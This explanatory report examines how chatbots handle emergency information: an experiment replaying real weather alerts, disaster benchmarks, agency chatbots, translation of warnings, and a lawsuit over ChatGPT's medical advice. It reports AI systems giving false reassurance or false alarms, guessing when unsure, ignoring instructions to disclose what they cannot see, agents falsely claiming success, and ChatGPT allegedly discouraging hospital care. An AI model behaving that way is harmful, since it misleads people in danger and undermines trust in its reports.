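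This is the best evidence that a chatbot can be better than a search engine for checking a rumour. But the stories had first appeared between December and July, and fact-checkers had already checked them, which nobody has had time to do for a tsunami warning issued 40 minutes ago.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links. Google's AI Overview, the best of these summaries, debunked most of the stories. It appeared for 27 of the 30 questions, and Google users cannot opt out of it.

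Some answers gave the right caution too late. When asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the false story to a French magazine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a success. A person in a hurry would probably stop reading before reaching the caution.

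Some of the strongest current models still often guess when they do not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often this happens by asking them factual questions on many subjects. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both running at maximum effort, the setting that gives a model the most time to reason.

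These rates cover only the questions a model cannot answer correctly, so they are not the shares of all answers that are wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra answers more questions correctly than almost any other model. A model that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives ten wrong answers per hundred questions. One that answers only 50 per cent correctly but guesses on 10 per cent of the rest gives five wrong answers and declines the other 45. The second model is less useful for a quiz but may be safer for a question about a live warning, when the person can look elsewhere.

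Developers can discourage guessing through the way they score a model's answers. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for either a mistake or "I don't know", a model can raise its expected score by guessing even when it is probably wrong. If the test instead deducts nine points for a mistake, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. Few developers would set the penalty that high for questions about films or football, but an even higher one would be reasonable for wrongly telling people on a Hawaiian beach that a tsunami warning is over.

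## What a chatbot says when it cannot see the official warning

Grok's false all-clear in Hawaii does not show how often chatbots get live warnings wrong. Independent researcher Fadurudeen set out to measure this for one assistant, Stormwise, by recording official alerts in October 2026 and testing it against them.

The idea came from an earlier test of the assistant in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning. Fadurudeen compared the full assistant with a version that had only the season and the current weather. The limited version stated that there were no active alerts, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

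### Replaying real alerts

From 19 to 23 October, Fadurudeen's software checked 61 American cities and six foreign ones every ten minutes, saving hourly weather readings and any alerts it found. Fadurudeen then selected 117 cases, each a snapshot of one place at one moment. The saved conditions let different versions of the assistant answer the same question about the same conditions long after the alerts had expired.

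An alert was active in 69 of the cases. The largest groups were coastal hazards (21), floods (13) and air quality (11), and the rest included winter weather, thunderstorms and fog. Another 32 cases, from American cities with no active alert, tested for false alarms. The last 16 came from outside the United States, where the Weather Service has no coverage. Fadurudeen included them to see whether the assistant would say so, but reports no results for them.

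All five versions used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed in whether they received the alerts and in their prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

| Version | Receives alerts | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full Stormwise | Yes | Stormwise's own |
| Alerts only | Yes | Neutral |
| Blind | No | Neutral |
| Blind with disclosure | No | Neutral, plus an instruction to say that it cannot see live alerts and to point to official sources |
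| Bare model | No | None, only the question "What should I do to prepare in" the place concerned |

Every version except the bare model had to fill in a form with the main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme", steps to take, and its reasoning. Stormwise's own prompt also told the model to say so plainly and briefly when there were no active alerts, and not to invent urgency.

### Calm answers during an alert

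Fadurudeen read all the answers to the 69 alert cases and sorted them by hand, with the version names hidden. Full Stormwise has only 66 answers because three of its requests failed.

| Version | False reassurance | Played down the alert | Wrong hazard | Handled correctly | Said it could not see alerts | No real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Stormwise | 0 | 3 | 4 | 58 | 0 | 1 |
| Alerts only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 65 | 0 | 1 |
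| Blind | 26 | 7 | 19 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind with disclosure | 31 | 3 | 13 | 9 | 12 | 1 |
| Bare model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 |

Without the alerts, the model gave false reassurance in 26 of 69 cases (37.7 per cent). The alerts-only version never did. Both versions answered the same cases, which makes the comparison strong, and chance would almost never produce a difference this large.

The 26 answers described calm or unremarkable conditions, or said there was no immediate threat. None said outright that no alert existed, as the Tucson answer had. One possible reason is that Stormwise's form had included "no active alerts right now" as an example of a main concern, and Fadurudeen removed the phrase from the neutral versions. The vaguer wording may be harder for users to recognize as misleading, because they can check "there are no alerts" against their phones, but a remark about calm weather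 may be true even when dangerous surf is on its way.

The chatbot that could not see the alert handled only 17 of the 69 cases correctly, presumably by guessing from the season and the weather. In another 19, it addressed a different hazard from the one in the alert, but at least did not tell people they were safe.

The bare model asked a clarifying question every time. This was reasonable, since the question did not mention weather and "prepare" could refer to anything. The model gave no false reassurance only because it gave no guidance, so the result is weak evidence of what ChatGPT or Claude would tell someone who asked directly whether a flood warning was active.

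### Telling the model to admit what it cannot see

In this experiment, telling an assistant that had no alert data to disclose this did not make it safe. With the instruction, it gave false reassurance in 31 of 69 cases (44.9 per cent), slightly more often than without it. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, since the result was worse with the instruction in 14 cases and better in nine.

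The main problem seems to be that the model rarely followed its instruction to disclose that it could not see alerts. Only 12 of the 69 answers did so. The form may have contributed, since it had a place for the main concern and the severity but none for what the assistant could not check. Fadurudeen has no firm explanation, and contrasts the result with a study by Zhu and colleagues of AI agents whose tools fail. In that study, an instruction to be transparent cut false claims of success from 22.8 to 9.3 per cent, and requiring the evidence in a fixed structure cut them to 0.8 per cent.

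Fadurudeen recommends that an assistant distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked" and tell the user which applies. The software around the model could do this without relying on the model, because it can record whether it has contacted the Weather Service.

### Alarm on a quiet day

The alerts-only version made the opposite error. It received an empty list in the 32 cases with no active alert, but still rated the severity above "none" in 28 of them (87.5 per cent).

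| Version | Any alarm | Alarm rated moderate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Full Stormwise | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts only | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Blind | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Blind with disclosure | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

Alerts are rare, so an error on quiet days affects many more people than the same error during an alert. Suppose that 1,000 people ask the alerts-only version about their area, and that 5 per cent of them happen to ask during an alert. The 5 per cent is an assumption. The assistant handled 65 of the 69 alert cases correctly, or about 94 per cent, so the numbers of right and false alarms would be

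50 × 0.94 ≈ 47 right alarms

950 × 0.875 ≈ 831 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 19 would be correct. People are more likely to ask when the sky looks threatening, which would improve the ratio, but correct alarms would outnumber false ones only if more than about 48 per cent of the questions came during an alert. Research on tornado warnings suggests that people comply less after a long run of false alarms, so they could learn to ignore an assistant like this.

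The figure of 831 overstates the harm because 27 of the 28 false alarms carried the mildest rating, "minor". If only "moderate" or higher counts as an alarm, that figure falls to about 30. Some of the 47 correct alarms would also no longer count, since the Weather Service rated 14 of the 69 alert cases as minor.

The blind version did much worse by this stricter standard, with about 445 false alarms in 950 quiet-day questions. The same version was also too calm during alerts. It may have failed in both ways partly because the two measures depend on different parts of the answer. A reply that rates the severity as "minor" and adds that there is no immediate threat would count as a false alarm on a quiet day and as false reassurance during a flood warning. Without the alert, the model has no way to distinguish these two situations, so an in-between answer will be wrong in one of them.

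Full Stormwise raised no false alarms, and Fadurudeen tested how much of this was due to the sentence about quiet days. Adding only that sentence to the neutral prompt cut false alarms from 28 of 32 to 10 of 32, or from 831 to about 297 in the calculation above. Removing it from Stormwise's own prompt produced only one false alarm in 32, so something else in that prompt, or its form, evidently also prevents false alarms, though nobody has identified what. With only 32 cases, full Stormwise's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 11 per cent, which would mean about 100 false alarms in the same calculation.

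### How much weight the experiment can bear

Fadurudeen built Stormwise, ran the experiment and was the only person to label the 342 answers to the alert cases. Hiding the version names only partly concealed which version wrote each answer, because an answer that cited a specific warning must have come from a version that could see it.

Fadurudeen also changed the labelling rules after the first results. He began with a yes-or-no judgement, under which six of full Stormwise's 66 answers (9.1 per cent) counted as false reassurance. On rereading them, he found that all six named the real alert and either played it down or dealt with it properly. He then wrote the finer categories in the table, and Stormwise's rate fell to zero. The change is uncomfortable because it improved the score of his own product, but he disclosed it and applied the new rules to every answer, and four answers that had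 passed the first judgement failed the second.

The main result holds even if playing down an alert also counts as false reassurance. The rate then becomes 3 of 66 for full Stormwise, 1 of 69 for the alerts-only version and 33 of 69 for the blind version.

Automatic scoring would have been badly misleading about disclosure. A program that searched the answers for telltale phrases found four of the 57 cases of false reassurance in the two blind versions, and its results implied that the instruction had cut the rate from 21.7 to 5.8 per cent. An earlier pilot had found no false reassurance in 16 cases with the instruction. Fadurudeen attributes this to the small sample, but if the true rate were 45 per cent, 16 answers in a row without false reassurance would occur less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the pilot must also have differed in its cases or its scoring.

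No alert in the set had the Weather Service's top rating, "extreme", and there were almost no tornado, hurricane, heat or fire-weather alerts in late October. The computer that collected the alerts was asleep for 77 per cent of the period, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as those for flash floods. The 69 cases represent only 59 separate events. Fadurudeen did not score the advice, so an answer that acknowledged a flood warning but told someone to drive through the water could still count as free of false reassurance.

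The study shows that this model could not reliably infer an alert from the weather, and that supplying the alert fixed the problem. The 37.7 per cent figure comes from one assistant, using one model, over one week. A general chatbot with web search might do better or worse.

An assistant that has the data can still mislead users. The Weather Service marks each alert as real or a test, but Stormwise did not check the mark, so it could have presented a test to users as a real tsunami warning. Ten cases in an early version of the set were tsunami warnings that turned out to be tests. Fadurudeen noticed this only because the model happened to identify one of them as a test.

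The other fault was a limit on the length of answers. Stormwise returned nothing for three of the 69 alert cases, one in Phoenix and two in Los Angeles. When Fadurudeen reran the failed cases, the answers came close to the limit, which suggests the originals had exceeded it. If so, people in the most complicated situations are the most likely to get no answer.

### What models know about disasters in general

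Models do much better on knowledge that does not change from hour to hour. *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, divided equally among eight kinds of disaster, including storms, floods and earthquakes. The best model, GPT-5.2, answered 93.1 per cent correctly from memory. It scored 99.7 per cent when given the passage that contained the answer, and 96.7 per cent when four distracting passages were added.

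The abstract's statement that performance "degrades sharply" when the documents are noisy fits some weaker models but not GPT-5.2, which dropped three percentage points and still did better than from memory. In a separate test, people checked how many of the necessary facts appeared in free-form answers. Gemma-7B, a small model, covered 72.9 per cent from memory and 89.7 per cent with the right passage, but when distracting passages were mixed in it covered 69.7 per cent, less than from memory.

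The models always received the right passage, along with others. Chen and colleagues therefore did not test what happens when a search returns four plausible pages but misses the right one, which is closer to the situation of a chatbot that cannot see an alert.

An older test looks much worse for the models, but its main figure is easy to misread because it measures raters' preferences. *RESPONSE* (Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 achieved only 37 per cent "correctness" on what to do immediately in a disaster. This was the share of cases in which human raters preferred its answer to one by an ordinary person recruited online, with each answer limited to 15 words. In one example, about a river flood that had disrupted transport, the person's answer was to announce the news of the flooding, while GPT-4 advised people to seek higher ground and avoid the floodwater. GPT-4's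 answer was rated less useful, although it was the better advice for someone standing near the river.

Newer models also benefit from data only if the data contain the answer. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, questions about a database of past wildfires. None got more than 16 per cent right from memory, and all got at least 88 per cent right once they could search the database. The models also had to forecast how many personnel a fire would need the next day. Giving them records of similar fires made five of the six less accurate, and two of them mostly copied the middle value from the records. Every model was less accurate than a forecast that repeated the current day's number.

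These were questions for fire managers. The public's questions during a fire are more like "has my road closed?", and researchers seldom test them. The wildfire question set in *GeoRisk-RAG* (2026), a study of when a system with retrieval should decline to answer, has 449 questions, including 112 about health and safety and 52 about homes and property. Only three are about a specific fire, so a model could score very well on the set and still be useless when a fire starts.

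### Getting live warnings to the user

Google's Public Alerts service shows official alerts without using a language model to describe them. The alerts appear in Search and Maps when someone's search matches an active one. In Maps on an Android phone, an orange banner appears above the results, and tapping it shows the details. According to Google, its American sources include the National Weather Service, the US Geological Survey and the National Tsunami Warning Center. They supply alerts in the same standard format that FEMA's gateway uses.

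This avoids most of the errors in Fadurudeen's experiment, but the service has gaps. An agency must run a suitable feed and Google must accept it, so a small county's evacuation order might not appear. Google also says it cannot guarantee that people searching in Maps will see every alert. Its help page lists Search, Maps, the Google app and Android as places where alerts appear, but not Gemini, Google's chatbot, so Gemini may not use the alerts when answering the same question.

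ChatGPT users can get official warnings through a weather app inside the chatbot. AccuWeather (2026) launched one in March that provides government advisories along with forecasts and radar. Users have to enable it and then share their location or type in a place. Harris (2026) cautions in *AccuWeather Launches ChatGPT Integration for Live Weather Updates* that the features available in ChatGPT may vary. AccuWeather's sample questions are about when to go for a run and whether it will rain on a holiday. People who set up the app for such purposes will have it in a storm, but few others will think to install it once a flood has started.

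A direct data feed takes even more work for the user to set up. Xweather's *MCP Server* connects ChatGPT to a commercial weather service, but the user must first switch on developer mode, add a web address and enter credentials. This process suits a programmer or an emergency manager, but a feed is useful to everyone else only if the chatbot's provider has connected it in advance.

Even a chatbot that can look up alerts has to know where the person is. Fadurudeen used the centre of each city as the location, but an alert can cover only one side of a city. A chatbot that looks up the wrong place could miss the alert and honestly report that there was none.

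### The rescue on Mount Shasta

Some people get into danger by relying on a chatbot beforehand. On 31 August 2026, rescuers brought three novice climbers down from Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot (4,322-metre) volcano in northern California, after a night in a canyon without enough food, water or warm clothing. News reports in early September focused on the men's use of Google's Gemini to plan the climb.

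Gemini gave three Mount Shasta hikers information about the route and what to pack, according to the Siskiyou County sheriff's office. ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) quotes the office as saying that Gemini advised them to bring "far less food and water than their group required" and that relying on it was "a critical misstep". Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) reports that the men also told rangers Gemini had recommended simple carbohydrates over fats because fats "take too long to digest".

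None of the accounts quotes the conversation, so it is not clear what the men asked. They carried supplies for an eight-hour climb. If they told Gemini that the climb would take eight hours, its food estimate may have been reasonable for the trip they described. If the eight-hour figure came from Gemini, the mistake was more serious, because everything else in the plan depended on that figure.

The timeline in FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* shows how quickly the plan failed.

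| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 3 am | The men leave their camp at 8,400 feet |
| 1 pm | They reach 11,000 feet, discuss turning back and go on |
| 3 pm | Of two other groups, one advises them to turn round and the other to continue |
| 7 pm | They reach the summit |
| 8 pm | With their navigation phone dead, they call 911 |
| About midnight | They stop at about 11,000 feet, one of them with an injured knee |
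| Monday, 9.30 am | Rangers reach them |
| 6.30 pm | They arrive back at the trailhead |

After ten hours the men had climbed less than half the height, and it was already past noon, the recommended time to turn back. Continuing would have been unwise whatever packing list they had followed. Gemini may not have mentioned the noon rule, or the men may have ignored it.

Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, told Jefferson Public Radio that "it wasn't terrible information" and that the men had also made bad decisions. The men, who had used YouTube and a phone app as well as Gemini, concluded that they had relied too much on AI and too little on their own critical thinking. The case is therefore reasonable evidence of overconfidence but weak evidence that Gemini made a factual error. The men called 911 once they were lost, so the case is not evidence that people in danger ask a chatbot first.

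In 2026, rangers on the mountain dealt with two other visitors who had trusted AI. One said she had camped in a prohibited area because ChatGPT had told her she could. The other carried an AI-generated map that, according to *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026), showed prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. Peterson also recounts the rescue of a 16-year-old from a ledge in British Columbia. News stories emphasised that he had planned his hike with Claude, but he later said he had also used Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails.

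The number of rescues has not risen so far. At Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the share of visitors who reported using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26 per cent in about a year. Yet Wyoming had recorded 312 search-and-rescue calls by late October 2026, compared with 466 in the whole of 2025 and 377 in 2024. Mount Shasta was on course for its usual dozen or so rescues. These totals could hide a small effect, because they also depend on the weather and visitor numbers, and they do not show how many people a chatbot persuaded to carry more water or stay at home.

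## Chatbots run by emergency agencies

Emergency agencies hold much of the information that general chatbots lack, so some have begun to offer their own chatbots. The Red Cross used one called Clara to counter conspiracy theories during Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster*. An official chatbot can keep to pages that the agency's staff have written and checked. But because it carries the agency's name, people have less reason to doubt an answer that is wrong or out of date.

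### California's fire chatbot

The California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection (CAL FIRE) put a chatbot called Ask CAL FIRE on its website in May 2025. According to the Governor of California's *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025), it answers common questions with information from that website and directs users to the relevant page for more. It covers subjects including protecting a house from embers, clearing brush around the house, and current fires larger than 10 acres. The state promised "near-real-time emergency information". It also said CAL FIRE would learn from the chatbot what people wanted to know, which officials can't see when people ask ChatGPT. According to CBS News' *Cal Fire debuts a new AI tool for Californians seeking wildfire information*, users cannot reach staff through the chatbot.

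Journalists tried out CAL FIRE's chatbot in its first weeks. The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) reports that Citibot, a South Carolina company, built the chatbot, which draws on the agency's main website and a second one about preparing for fires.

| Question | What the chatbot answered |
|---|---|
| Which fires are active? | A correct list |
| Is the Ranch Fire contained? | 50 per cent, from an update six days old, when the current figure was 85 per cent |
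| What should I have in my evacuation kit? | A list of items |
| The same, but asking about a "go bag", "wildfire ready kit" or "fire preparedness kit" | No list, only a referral to the preparation site |
| Who issues evacuation orders? | Sometimes law enforcement, which is right, and sometimes that it did not know |
| Does CAL FIRE have any job openings? | None, when the state's job site showed two |

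It could not give any information about evacuation orders for particular fires.

The chatbot's answer about jobs was wrong, although The Markup writes that it gave no incorrect answers. The containment figure would also mislead anyone who overlooked its date. Because the fire was dying down, the old figure made the danger look greater than it was, but a six-day-old update on a growing fire would understate the danger.

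Two of the three phrases that failed in questions about the evacuation kit appear on the preparation site, so the chatbot did not find information that was there. Mila Gascó-Hernandez, who studies government chatbots at the University at Albany, told The Markup that people facing a fire will not stop to think about "the nice way to ask the chatbot".

Issac Sanchez, CAL FIRE's deputy chief of communications, agreed that people could reasonably expect answers about evacuations. If a fire had no evacuation orders, he said, the chatbot should reply that "there doesn't appear to be any". This could be dangerous because law enforcement issues the orders, and a chatbot that reads only CAL FIRE's pages might miss one that a sheriff issued ten minutes ago. The fire agency would then be falsely reassuring people. Fadurudeen's distinction between "no alert found" and "alerts not checked" applies here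 too.

Before the launch, Sanchez and a team of about four tested the chatbot with questions they expected the public to ask. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told The Markup that an agency should set its criteria before choosing a supplier, and that ideally an independent body should write the tests. Gascó-Hernandez also thought members of the public should have tried the chatbot first. Either step would probably have caught the problem with "go bag".

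The documented changes are modest. In early May, the chatbot could not answer "What can you help me with?". By mid-June, it replied that it could cover current fires, jobs, examinations and CAL FIRE's programmes. The agency was also reviewing users' questions to correct the answers. In an undated post on the website Gondola, CAL FIRE still advertises the chatbot for active incidents, but tells people to follow their county sheriff and local emergency office for evacuation orders. That is safer than the reply Sanchez suggested, but a frightened person then has to search a second time.

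No independent retest seems to have appeared since, so it is unclear whether the chatbot still gives old containment figures. In August 2026, CAL FIRE's home page had a table listing the current acreage and containment of 18 active fires. A chatbot that read this table whenever someone asked would be as current as the page. The agency has also chosen a separate platform, AwareCA, for near-real-time updates and notifications about nearby threats, according to Firehouse's *CAL FIRE Selects New Public Safety Information Platform*.

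Live data would not solve every problem with the wording of questions. When Zhao and colleagues let models search their wildfire database, the two open models did worse than the four commercial ones, and the gap widened when the questions used plain words, as people in a fire do, instead of the database's own labels.

### Approved documents or the open web

Ask CAL FIRE uses curated retrieval, in which a chatbot may use only documents its provider has approved, rather than search the open web. Curation keeps out rumours, partisan sites and old blog posts, but the chatbot cannot answer questions that the approved documents do not cover.

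The British government made the same choice for GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about public services. Its standards require answers to strictly follow the GOV.UK pages it retrieves (Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026)). In two public trials, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions (Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026)). Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76 per cent in an early test to 90 per cent, so even this carefully curated system still got about one answer in ten wrong. It launched in May 2026 with links to the source pages and a policy of not giving advice (Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026)). An emergency agency could hardly adopt that policy, because a good warning tells people exactly what to do.

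The best direct comparison of the two designs comes from a service unrelated to emergencies. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, shortly before Iceland's referendum on resuming membership talks. A language model wrote 287 questions based on the public debate. The service answered each one twice, once from about 670 approved articles and once by searching the web, using Google's Gemini models both times. Five reviewers assessed 449 of the answers and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

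| | Approved articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Accurate, among those that answered it | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, among those that answered it | 87% | 72% |
| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

In 87 per cent of the cases where the curated version did not address the question, it declined with the reply that the service's material was insufficient. When both versions answered, they were about equally accurate, at 89 and 85 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance.

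The last row is not a fair comparison, as Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewers could flag an approved article only for being out of date, and a web page only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. The 35 per cent figure is still informative without the comparison. 87 of the 110 flags on web sources were for untrustworthiness, often because the page was an opinion piece or came from a partisan outlet. Answers with flagged sources were not significantly worse at addressing the question or avoiding invented content, so a reader would have had trouble telling them from the rest.

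Out of 100 questions, these rates give roughly

approved articles: 43.2 accurate answers, 5.3 inaccurate ones

open web: 77.8 accurate answers, 13.7 inaccurate ones.

Searching the web adds about 35 accurate answers and eight inaccurate ones, so it is the better design unless an inaccurate answer does more than four times as much harm as an accurate one does good. An inaccurate answer about fishing quotas probably doesn't do that much harm, but one about whether to leave the house easily could. This calculation treats a refusal as harmless, although someone who gets one during a fire loses time.

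The approved articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and many of the questions were about 2026, so an up-to-date archive would have covered more of them. The reviewers, whom the paper calls domain experts, were students with a background in European affairs, and they could see which version had produced each answer. These limitations don't undermine the basic trade-off, but the size of the gap in coverage is specific to this archive.

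As a compromise, an agency could let the chatbot search the web and tell it which sites to prefer. Einarsson and colleagues tested this by running a model with and without a list of trusted sites in its prompt. Listed sites received 21 per cent of citations with the list and 12 per cent without it. Unlisted sites were not necessarily bad, but an agency that wants only official sources evidently has to block the others in software, because a prompt is not enough.

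Unlike the curated Icelandic service, general chatbots seldom decline to answer. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, on questions about benefits, tax, health and other public services. They had a language model write 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages, with the questions in the style of Reddit requests for advice. They then checked the models' replies against those answers. The models rarely declined questions they could not answer, wrote too much, and varied a great deal in accuracy from one question to the next. Requiring shorter replies sometimes reduced accuracy.

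Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* presents the audit as showing that popular models cannot provide reliable information about key services. The institute's own summary is milder, saying that models of all sizes "can do the job" but are hard to rely on because they are inconsistent. Majithia and colleagues adjusted the reference answers so that they would not needlessly refer people to another authority. This makes sense in a test of facts, but it limits what the audit can show about emergencies, where a referral to the sheriff may be the best answer a fire chatbot can give.

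### The Florida hurricane experiment

An accurate chatbot is of little use if people ignore it. Lananna's *Can AI be used for crisis communication?* describes the work of Eva Zhao at the University of North Carolina, who studies how chatbots could help agencies reach people of different cultural backgrounds. For an experiment published in 2025, she and her colleagues recruited 441 Black, Hispanic and white Florida residents. The participants imagined a hurricane was due in the coming weeks and spent an average of nearly seven minutes asking a GPT-4 chatbot how to prepare. The chatbot played a member of a Florida emergency management team.

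The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot's tone was formal or casual, with slang and emojis in the casual version. For Black and Hispanic participants, they also varied whether the chatbot was culturally tailored. The tailored version used a familiar name, suggested culturally relevant supplies and, for Hispanic participants, offered Spanish. All white participants got the generic version.

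The formal chatbot seemed more credible and less friendly. However, people who found a chatbot friendly also tended to find it credible, so the two effects worked against each other. On a seven-point scale, the researchers' estimates imply a total effect of formality on credibility of about

0.58 − (1.00 × 0.45) = 0.13 points.

This is very small, and the simple correlation between tone and credibility was indistinguishable from zero. An agency that only changed its prose from casual to formal should expect almost no gain in credibility.

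Tailoring the chatbot did not raise its credibility ratings overall. Black and Hispanic participants did rate the tailored chatbot's information as somewhat more relevant to their community (3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.38), and those who saw the information as relevant also found the chatbot more credible.

People who found the chatbot credible were more inclined to look for information from government agencies, to share what they had learned and to feel prepared. The researchers did not assign credibility at random, so these links may only reflect that trusting people give higher ratings to everything. They measured preparedness by asking participants whether they agreed with statements such as knowing what to do in a hurricane, and did not check whether participants bought water or left when told to. Intentions formed in a seven-minute exercise may not last until a storm arrives.

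The average credibility rating was 5.92 out of 7, but the experiment did not measure how often the chatbot was right. The chatbot had no current local data, such as which nearby shelters were open, and sometimes gave only general advice to visit official websites.

### When officials ask the chatbot

Curated retrieval assumes that an expert has checked the official material. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast, an emergency manager in an Alabama county used a chatbot to make a graphic, which he published, of where a "sting jet", a narrow stream of violent wind, might threaten the coast. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) attributes the account to Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, whom a meteorologist had called about the graphic. According to Myers, the manager wanted people in his county to focus on the risk, and the chatbot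 did what he wanted, but the result "was not meteorologically accurate".

A resident who ignored social media and went straight to the county could still have been misled. A chatbot restricted to official pages could have repeated the county's error and cited the county as its source.

Most emergency agencies do not let their staff use generative AI, Bittle reports, but Myers and most other specialists believe that many use it anyway. One good reason to use it is to make alerts easier to understand. In *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, Snair, Miller and Erwin give an invented alert about a chemical leak that orders everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols immediately", meaning that people in the danger zone should stay indoors. A language model can translate that into plain English in seconds, and an official who knows the facts can check the result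 just as fast.

The Alabama graphic was different because the manager asked the chatbot to supply the meteorology as well as the presentation. A county emergency manager may not have the training to notice that a wind forecast is wrong, and readers are unlikely to notice either. Texas Connect (2025) describes research in which people often found AI-written emergency messages more credible than those written by humans. This credibility helps when the facts are right, but it can also lead people to trust a mistaken forecast.

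### AI translation of warnings

About 26 million people in the United States have limited English, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. The National Weather Service sends all its phone alerts in English and Spanish. Between December 2019 and December 2024, state and local authorities sent most of their phone alerts, which may contain evacuation orders, in English only. Someone who reads only Spanish could therefore learn that a flood was coming but miss the order to leave.

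The Weather Service uses AI to translate some forecasts, watches and warnings into Spanish, simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. By December 2025, the National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of the local forecast offices were taking part. Officials told GAO that AI could make translation faster and cheaper. GAO found that the service had set no measurable goals for the project, had not worked out what staff and money it needed, and had not updated its plan for the longer term. These findings are about management rather than the quality of the translations, which the service will have trouble demonstrating without measurable goals. The service's parent agency agreed to write a new plan.

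From 2028, American mobile carriers will have to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages. Translators can check a template long before a storm, but not a warning that a machine translates as it goes out. Templates are less suited to details such as which side of a highway must evacuate.

Translating messages from the public is harder, because people in danger write carelessly and in their own way. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, studied a system that translates text messages to a 911 centre in Ohio and is advertised as supporting 55 languages. In September 2025, two of them visited the centre with colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali, and both colleagues had problems with the system. It was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, which people rarely use in text messages. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari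 script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. One of the testers didn't know how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

These failures would not show up in a count of supported languages, and the same caution applies to the 70 languages that Ask CAL FIRE supports. All the questions that The Markup quoted were in English.

The supplier had given the 911 centre no data on how well the system translated, and no human translator checked its translations, even afterwards. Court and colleagues could not establish exactly what kind of model the system used. Their visit exposed problems that the centre could have found by asking a few local residents to send a text, although one visit with two testers is not enough to calculate an error rate.

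Local news coverage suggested that people could now text "instead of relying on language interpreters". The city already provides human interpreters for voice calls, which the centre's staff told the researchers they always prefer because they can hear distress and background noise. However, someone hiding from an attacker may be unable to speak, and an imperfect translation may be the only help available to them.

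The dispatcher sees both the original message and the translation, but usually cannot read the original. The person texting does not see the translation or the detected language, and is not told that a machine is involved. Court and colleagues want both sides to see both versions, because the person texting is more likely to know enough English to spot a mistake than the dispatcher is to know Nepali. They accept that long disclaimers could slow people down in an emergency, and say that researchers should test this.

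## What providers owe people in an emergency

On 21 July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. He alleges that ChatGPT explained away his symptoms for weeks and discouraged him from going to hospital, until blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. If someone stayed on a beach because a chatbot wrongly reported that a tsunami warning had ended, and sued, the case would involve most of the same legal questions.

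### What Winters alleges

Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026) is the complaint Winters's lawyers filed, so it gives one side's account. Winters began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT advised him to consult a health professional. His lawyers say it gave such advice less often as he used it more. By March 2025 it was giving him a daily dosing schedule of supplements for a bowel condition.

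| When | What the complaint describes |
|---|---|
| 4 June 2025 | Winters feels dizzy at home and sends ChatGPT his blood pressure. It concludes that his vital signs are normal |
| 8 June | He breaks off a sermon because of dizziness. An emergency crew examines him and says he appears stable. ChatGPT later tells him to take it easy |
| 10 June | Unable to stand, he crawls to the bathroom. ChatGPT explains how to get back to his recliner but does not tell him to seek care |
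| About two weeks before the embolism | ChatGPT tells him his condition would be serious only after at least 8 to 10 more episodes |
| Hours before | He mentions a tender groin, and ChatGPT calls it "not something dangerous" |
| 13 July | With chest pain and shortness of breath, he calls 911. Scans show large clots in both lungs |

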